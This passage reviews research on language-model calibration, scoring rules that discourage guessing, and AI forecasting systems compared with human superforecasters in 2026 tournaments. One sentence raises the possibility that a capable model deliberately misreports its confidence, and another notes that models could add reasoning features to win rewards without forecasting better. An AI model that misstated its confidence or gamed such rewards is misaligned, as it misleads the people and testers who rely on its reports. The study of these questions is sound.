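Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated numerical confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, but in 2024 Xiong and colleagues found that it still tended to be too high. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared token-based and stated confidence on common and rare facts. On the rare ones, token-based confidence fell very low, as it should, while the models' stated judgments of what they knew remained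 overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model puts 70 percent of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. It could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from that meaning whenever it is 70 percent confident. Training rewards such improvements, so a well-trained model should already have made the easy ones. This one is easy only if the model can estimate, before writing its first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The argument does not extend to post-training that rewards preferred answers, because such a reward is not a proper score.

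More than 650 experiments tested the explanation on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help isolate the cause. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a third that was also trained on people's preferences between answers.

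Reasoning step by step can also break calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models worked through grade-school math problems, the most common of the 50 answers to a problem was almost always correct, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. The agreement among the answers therefore understated how reliable the most common one was.

Post-training sometimes improves calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that post-training moved the stated probabilities of Qwen and Llama models in opposite directions. The effect seems to depend on what a particular developer's training rewards.

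### Why guessing pays, and how to change that

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods confidently because training and testing reward guesses. Part of the problem arises before post-training, since a model that can't tell a false statement from a fact will sometimes produce the false one. Most tests make it worse by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5 percent chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and loses nothing. Training that rewards only correct answers has the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference.

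Kalai and colleagues want to change how the dominant benchmarks score uncertain answers, because adding a separate test of hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else. One way is to penalize errors. With the three-point penalty above, answering raises a model's expected score only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues (2025) change the training reward instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward includes a Brier term. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

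reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is the usual penalty for misreporting confidence, and it vanishes when q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with the chance that the answer is right, so the model still does best by finding the best answer. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has an expected reward near zero if the model states 5 percent confidence, and about −0.81 if it states 95 percent.

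Not every proper score would work here, because some can encourage a model to state its confidence honestly and still encourage bad answers. With the log score in place of the Brier term, a model whose best answer has a 50 percent chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn exactly 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The wrong answer would earn a higher expected reward whenever the best answer's chance of being right was below about 65 percent.

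Developers already use rewards of this general kind. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes Laya, a model that returns a probability for each permitted option and is trained with a reward that combines three strictly proper scores. Such training should help most on questions like those the developer used. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia predictor failed on story completion, which is a reason to test models trained this way on other kinds of questions too.

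The leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

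But a model can have a low guessing rate without being well calibrated. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gets 10 of the remaining 20 wrong, while another answers 40 correctly and gets 12 of the remaining 60 wrong. The first has a guessing rate of 50 percent and the second 20 percent, but the second makes more false statements. Anyone choosing between them should look at how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

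### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into a multiple-choice test. They recorded the token probability of each answer and separately asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". Then they asked the same questions again and let the model decline to answer.

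In all four models, token-based and stated confidence were only loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Token-based confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was more confident and questions where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while it was answering. The model declined 66.5 percent of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0 percent when they raised it. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like confidence to decide whether to answer.

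A model may still use its confidence poorly when deciding whether to answer. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer to each of the 1,000 questions, it got 637 right. When it was allowed to decline and the prompt urged caution, it declined 566, which avoided 229 wrong answers but lost 337 right ones. It also did poorly when told to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold. When its token-based confidence, after correction for miscalibration, was 80 percent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 percent, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent.

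In other experiments, the models act sensibly on bad estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned a dollar for each accepted contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers picked the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success.

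The models chose roughly as a rational agent with their estimates would, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many offers. Experience helped some of them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers and its profits had risen, while GPT-4.1 had hardly changed. Sonnet had mainly become more cautious. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. A tester who looked only at stated confidence would have missed most of the improvement, though the profits alone might have led them to credit Sonnet with better self-knowledge.

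A model's decisions can also contain information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has gathered about the patient, also knowing its decision should not help anyone predict whether the patient has the condition.

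Adding the decision improved predictions of the patient's condition in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task, according to the study's main statistical test, but the practical difference was often small. It reduced the prediction error by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and in several cases there was no measurable gain.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a broader test with newer models. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf. They made 16 requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision. Several of the decision requests posed the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability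 exceeded one third, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could bet one point to win two. All three give a threshold of one third, so a consistent model should act in the same cases.

Weaker models were less consistent, and many demanded a higher probability when the problem was worded as a bet. The strongest models were close to consistent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra acted near the thresholds it was given. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90 percent as well as all the remaining responses together. For one-off decisions with two possible states of the world, asking these models for a probability is now a fairly good way to find out what they will act on.

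The timing of a measurement still matters, because a model's confidence can change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an agent choosing whether to move up, down, left or right changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Even when it gave one move a probability above 90 percent, it had about a 9 percent chance of switching at least once more. Token probabilities measured before or during the reasoning may therefore have little relation to the final decision.

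Which measure of confidence to score depends on how people will use the system. If it advises someone, its stated confidence matters most, because that is what the person will act on. A stated confidence with a good record is useful even if the model's token probabilities are poorly calibrated. If the system acts by itself, its choices matter most, and well-calibrated stated confidence gives no protection if the system ignores it. In either case, testers should check that the stated number and the choices agree, since a number that predicts the system's choices is more likely to explain them. Yamin and colleagues caution that even a perfect result would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently capable model. Token probabilities are mainly useful to developers, who can see them and correct for their biases.

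### From quiz answers to forecasts

Most of the tests so far ask about settled facts. A model that gives Sugeno a 60 percent chance of having won the award in 2010 is unsure only because of gaps in what it has learned. But nobody could have been certain in advance whether North Korea would launch a new missile before May 2014, so part of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. Calibration on a quiz shows that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, but a forecaster also has to judge how unpredictable events are.

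Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is a useful sign of ignorance on a quiz, but it is a less reliable guide to the model's confidence in a forecast. Suppose a model gives a launch a 20 percent chance of happening, and a tester asks it 50 times whether the launch will happen. It may well answer "no" every time, since "no" is more likely to be right. The answers all agree, so their semantic entropy is 0, although the model is far from certain. To measure its confidence, the tester has to ask for the probability itself, or offer bets at different odds and see which ones the model takes.

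Good results on a quiz may not carry over to forecasting either. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration applies to questions that resemble the training text, and no text can contain the outcomes of future events. Cho and Koshiyama found that models repeated a rate without bias when a scenario stated it, such as a 25 percent acceptance rate. But all 16 models were systematically biased when they had to work out a probability themselves. Most forecasts require a model to work out a probability, while a quiz is closer to testing whether it can repeat one.

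A forecasting system also has to decide when it has searched enough. The agent in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes down a probability and a summary of the evidence at each step, then either searches further or submits its forecast. On one question, five runs all began at 50 percent but soon diverged as their searches found different evidence, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between them. Murphy averages several runs, which improves the scores. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping the written probability and summary also reduced the typical spread between runs on prediction-market questions from 9.4 to 3.0 points.

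Before submitting a forecast, Murphy's software raises any probability below 2 percent to 2 percent and lowers any above 98 percent to 98 percent, to limit the damage from misplaced certainty. A tournament score therefore measures the whole system, including its search tools, the averaging and these limits. It may be a poor guide to the same model's confidence when someone simply asks it for advice.

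## How accurate AI forecasters are and what the tournaments test

The most accurate AI forecasters are systems in which software directs one or more language models to search for information, make estimates and combine them. In 2026 the best of these systems scored about as well as the best human forecasters. Some tournaments show the systems a market's estimate before they answer, which makes it harder to tell how much of the accuracy comes from their own forecasting.

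### How a forecasting system works

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subagents (separate model runs that each work on part of the problem) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 percent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. It reasoned that a halving would require researchers to defeat more than 200 viruses, regulators to approve the products in time, people to bother using them against a mild illness, and someone to measure the fall. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. All three may be making the same mistake, and nobody can check their forecasts until 2040.

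Cassi AI's system, the top-ranked AI on ForecastBench in July 2026, follows a similar sequence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

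The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simpler bots of its own to compare language models. Each bot searches the internet and gives the results to a model with a prompt of about thirty lines. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combined forecast, so that random errors in single runs partly cancel out.

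Many systems then correct the combined number. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots recalibrate their forecasts and cap extreme ones.

The software built around a model matters more than it used to. Metaculus enters simple bots in its tournaments, and the highest-placed one came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus has estimated that good forecasting software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, though several people in the field told Alexander that this was too low. Extra reasoning also helps. All eight models that Metaculus ran at both standard and higher reasoning effort scored better at the higher setting.

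### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from templates and data series, including records of armed conflict.

AI systems answer new rounds of questions as they come out, but the human forecasts they are compared with are much older. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst who recomputed the benchmark's scores, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. The leaderboard uses the median of their forecasts, so the human score of 68.9 measures the accuracy of a small group's combined forecast, not that of a typical superforecaster. The leaderboard also gives their 57 resolved market questions the same total weight as their 521 resolved data-series questions, so half of the human score depends on 57 outcomes.

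On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from this baseline. It tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and reported one-sided p-values:

| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

The superforecasters still had the best overall score. If Cassi's system were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time, so the data give almost no reason to think the system is worse. But a high p-value does not prove equality, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference. The results for xAI and Google DeepMind favor the humans slightly more but are also inconclusive.

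Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas data-series questions favour machines that can look up many base rates. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on data-series questions. The institute cautions that the margins of error overlap substantially, the results may shift as more questions resolve, and the statistical link back to 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

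A week later, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, published *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the comparison sets AI systems that keep improving against two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and the original project's experiments found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also doubts that market questions are as demanding as the institute suggests. One example was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can approach with a sports database.

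Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teamwork is good. The median of 39 forecasts captures some of the benefit of a crowd, but not what people learn by arguing with each other. The difference in questions seems to matter less, at least for the market questions. Dominus found that forecasters beat the market by more when its price is uncertain, so a favourable mix of questions could have made the humans look better than they are. When he corrected for their mix, their margin over the market, 0.0173 in Brier score, changed by only 0.0006.

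The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In October, Harford reported that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results appear to have come out by early December. Until they do, the claim of parity on ForecastBench depends on forecasts people made before any of the leading systems existed.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

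FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, gives professionals and bots the same questions at about the same time, so their scores can be compared without correcting for difficulty. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, without access to the professionals' forecasts.

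Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals did not answer. Otherwise it would be choosing bots that had been lucky on the very questions used for the match. It then combines each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the bot team's score is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

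If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the two probabilities of "no". A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus's spring report and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give the following averages:

| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
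| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

The bots would score −20.03 if they gave a 41 percent chance to an outcome to which the professionals gave 50 percent, and −0.26 if they gave it 49.9 percent. The professionals have won every match, but their lead in summer 2026 was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 93 percent of the time.

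This is better evidence of near-equality than ForecastBench's p-values, both because the questions were the same and because Metaculus gives a confidence interval. For spring, the 95 percent interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, which makes a large professional lead unlikely. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too big to be noise, though the further change between spring and summer could easily be. Good Judgment's reply cites Metaculus as finding that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

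The comparison is between teams, and individual results are less even. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, according to Wilson, down from nine of the ten in the spring. The choice of bots for a team also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, presumably because the many weak forecasts pulled the combined forecast away from the best ones.

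The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. The summer cup was still running on 20 August, when the standings reproduced by de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, were:

| Place on 20 August 2026 | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
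| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel (human) | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus (human) | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places in the interim standings, but a few surprising outcomes can reorder a contest of fifty questions. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions and citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. "Equals" fits the evidence better than "beats", since the professional team was still slightly ahead in the FutureEval results published on 1 December.

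### How much comes from the market price

A system can get a respectable score on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price it is shown, which dates from ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens can be read as a probability of about 36 percent. Because the price sums up what many people believe, a system that repeats it is relying on their judgment instead of making its own forecast.

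Such a system would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, and Dominus calls this score the *copier line*. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it and Cassi's system 5.7 points above, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below it.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. The median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Even when given the price, the models did worse than the price itself, so on average their changes to it made the forecasts less accurate. The specialised systems have tools that these baseline models lack, and would probably do much better than them without a price.

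Dominus also tested 527 entries separately against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. ForecastBench compares each entry with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the price the systems were shown. A system that copied the older price would therefore lose slightly, so the test is a little harsher than Dominus suggests when he says the entries lost to the price they were shown. It is still fair to systems with internet access, which could have looked up the newer price.

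No entry reliably beat the market once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. With a 95 percent interval, 2.5 percent of forecasters with no real advantage will look better than the market by luck. About 90 entries were close enough to the market to have no real edge in either direction, so roughly two of them should look better by luck. Two entries did look better than the market, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median.

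That makes both results look like luck, but Dominus points out that other people had already singled out these two in the July dispute, so he did not find them by searching 527 entries for a winner. Tested alone, Cassi's system has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters 0.017. It is therefore reasonable to think that both added something to the market, while doubting that the rest of the leaderboard did.

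The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Agreeing with a market price after checking it is sensible, and a forecaster who ignored it out of pride would usually do worse. But an examiner cannot tell from the final forecasts alone whether a system checked the price or just repeated it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard came within half a percentage point of the market on 67 percent of its forecasts.

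Another test is whether a system's forecast adds information for someone who already knows the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) estimates this over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added almost nothing, and larger models were no better, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The human figure comes from a single round, so its size is uncertain. Whether a forecast adds information matters to people who want advice, because they can look up a market price themselves and most decisions concern events on which no market exists.

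An AI system can make money on prediction markets even if its forecasts improve little on market prices on average, because a bettor can choose which markets to enter. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander points out that an AI system can search hundreds of markets every week and bet only on the few whose prices look wrong. ForecastBench entrants, however, have to answer every market question, and in half of them the price is already within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent.

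Even an AI system's independent forecast may depend less on judgment than a human's would. De Neufville has come to think that human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. A system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. He still considers AI's judgment generally worse than people's. If he is right, a system may match a person's score with more research and worse judgment, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would advise someone when there is little to look up.

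### Interest rates and tests on past events

The Financial Times compared how an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, according to Good Judgment. The newspaper ran the system on decisions from November 2024 onward, and its accuracy matched the market's. This may be because the system used market data. Its forecast for April 2026 "relied heavily on market-based trackers", according to the system's own explanation. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

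Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was sometimes below 90. This is weak evidence of better judgment because, when the event happens, a forecast of 100 percent beats one of 92 percent by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. The test also covers little more than a dozen decisions, since the Fed normally makes eight scheduled ones a year.

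Good Judgment's other example is from 2023, when futures prices shifted sharply toward an end to the Fed's rate increases after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had not signaled a stop, and further increases followed. A system that starts from market prices would have shifted its forecast with them.

The Financial Times used a *backtest*, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests give results immediately, but they can *leak*, meaning that information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system and gives away the answer. A model trained on text from 2025 may have memorized what the Fed did in November 2024. A search tool may return an old article that its publisher has since updated, or a page whose title mentions the result. Developers can also leak answers unintentionally by adjusting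 a system until it does well on a set of past questions and then reporting its score on the same set.

Leaked answers to a small share of questions can change a ranking. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.149 without leaks, but it learns the answer to one question in ten. If those questions are of average difficulty, its score falls to about 0.134. That improvement is as large as the gap Bosse and colleagues found between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on questions about real events.

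The Financial Times tried to prevent leakage by accounting for the model's knowledge cutoff. This addresses what the model learned in training, but an examiner also has to restrict what it can look up. Live tournaments such as ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leakage because the answers do not exist yet. The organisers have to wait for the answers, which is why FutureEval's questions resolve within months.

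### Whether people are already near the limit

AI forecasters have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters, but whether they can go much further is disputed. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform" trained people at geopolitical forecasting, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that AI can far surpass people only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, such as chess, and that much of the error in forecasting elections is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves. They think trained people are already close to the limit this sets on accuracy.

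Only part of a forecaster's expected Brier score depends on skill. The rest comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. For events with a true chance of 20 percent, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.16, while one who always says 30 percent expects 0.17. Being off by ten percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to the 0.16 that no forecaster can avoid. Forecasters would get similar scores if Narayanan and Kapoor were right, but also if people still had a lot to learn.

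Nobody can observe the true probability of an event, so researchers have to infer the limit of forecasting accuracy from what forecasters achieve. Human experts have been far from that limit before without knowing it. The specialists in Tetlock's early research would have been a poor guide to how predictable politics was, since superforecasters later did much better than experts had seemed able to.

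Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he writes that he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and hasn't found a decisive refutation. He treats it as a test of how far AI can improve in other skills, such as persuasion. If AI forecasting matches the best people and then stops improving, something may be special about that level, and AI may stop there in other skills too. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect AI to surpass the best people in those skills as well. On the trend he cites, bots should be well beyond the best human forecasters by the middle of 2027. He expects a good indication within a year of his July 2026 post and a decisive answer within two years.

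The results so far fit both views. Alexander concludes that bots may be very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else. The 17 entries that beat the superforecasters on data-series questions don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns geopolitical events. The recent near-tie in FutureEval doesn't confirm their prediction either, because AI systems would also draw level with people if they were in the process of overtaking them.

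A decisive contest would give new geopolitical questions to AI systems and to teams of trained people who can talk to each other and use ordinary software. It would also need many questions. The spring FutureEval match had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so it could have detected a four-point lead but not a one-point lead. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions. The two sides should agree beforehand on how large a lead would count as "meaningful".

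A clear and growing AI lead would refute the prediction, but a plateau at the human level would be harder to interpret. It could mean that people have already reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, or that the systems rely so heavily on market prices and human commentary that they reproduce people's mistakes. Averaging the AI and human forecasts could help distinguish these explanations. If the average consistently beat both, neither had reached the limit.

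## Whether forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar events and better reasoning

Such a contest would show who forecasts geopolitics more accurately, but people who want to judge an AI by its forecasts also need its score to indicate how well it would handle questions that don't appear in tournaments. A good score could come from habits of thought that work almost anywhere, or from habits that happen to suit tournament questions. It is hard to tell which until the forecaster faces unfamiliar questions.

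### What goes with accuracy in people

The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests before they could take part. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared the results with more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The more accurate forecasters were better at finding patterns and reasoning from them, knew more about politics, and were more open-minded, meaning they gave fair weight to evidence against their own views. They also thought longer before answering and revised their forecasts more often.

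These are only correlations, but the project also randomly assigned people to teams and to training in probability, and both improved accuracy. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year.

To find out how stable the skill was, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, followed forecasters from one season of the tournament to the next. They calculated how strongly several indicators correlated with a person's accuracy over a season (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one):

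| Indicator | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 |
| Making small revisions instead of large ones | 0.57 |
| Quality of written explanations, as scored by a language model | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 |
| Length of written explanations | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.70 means that last season's accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between people this season, which is a lot for a human skill. But some of this stability probably reflects effort. The measure multiplies a forecaster's average accuracy by the share of questions she answered, and she scores higher if she keeps her forecasts up to date. Some people keep up this work longer than others. A language model updates its forecasts as often as its developer tells it to, so frequent updating isn't evidence of good judgment in a model.

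Some evidence suggests that the skill extends beyond tournaments. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tests, including tests of whether their judgments obeyed the rules of probability and whether they judged similar cases alike. The superforecasters did at least as well as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on every test. These tests still resemble forecasting, though, because careful and consistent use of numbers helps with both.

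The habits that mark a good forecaster may also differ between fields. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Those who changed their estimates most after a group discussion ended up the most accurate, whereas in the geopolitical tournament smaller changes went with greater accuracy. The result was exploratory, and revising an estimate once after a discussion is different from updating it for months as news comes in. Even so, a tester who treated small revisions as a general sign of good judgment would have picked the wrong people in this study.

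### Whether accurate forecasters reason better

Karvetski and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o examine 55,463 explanations that forecasters wrote in the tournament. For each explanation, it marked sixty patterns as absent, partly present or clearly present. The patterns included statistical reasoning, such as checking how often similar things had happened before, and oversimplifying a complicated situation. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to combine the marks into a single quality score, which they tested on explanations the procedure had not learned from.

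The quality score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The single-forecast correlation is low partly because luck strongly affects any one outcome. Extreme confidence and one-sided evidence were associated with worse forecasts. One of the best signs of an accurate forecast was an explanation that supported the forecaster's number.

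Someone choosing among advisers could use the quality score to rule out a few weak forecasters, but not to pick the best of the rest. When the researchers sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by score, accuracy rose by 0.24 on a standardised scale between the lowest group and the third-lowest, but by only 0.08 across the top three.

Human readers seemed to do worse. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, and their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the quality score. They rated longer explanations higher, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. But the comparison was not quite fair, because GPT-4o saw the probability that went with each explanation and the human readers did not, so they could hardly mark someone down for answering 99 percent.

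On newer questions, which resolved in 2025, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the quality score did (0.19 against 0.16), but the quality score was still better at predicting a forecaster's average accuracy (0.46 against 0.33). GPT-4o's training data ended in 2023, so it could not have included the outcomes of these questions.

Accuracy and good reasoning are loosely linked in people, and the link could easily be weaker in AI systems. People differ in whether they look up base rates, so a base rate in someone's explanation is some evidence of how carefully that person reasoned. But a language model can add a base rate, a counterargument and a modest tone to any conclusion. If developers rewarded models for explanations with these features, the features would become more common whether or not the forecasts improved.

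### AI progress as a test of transfer

Most good forecasters have done badly at predicting progress in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

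Todd also scored himself. He had expected faster progress than most people on the two tests at the top of this table, and still fell far short:

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
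| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

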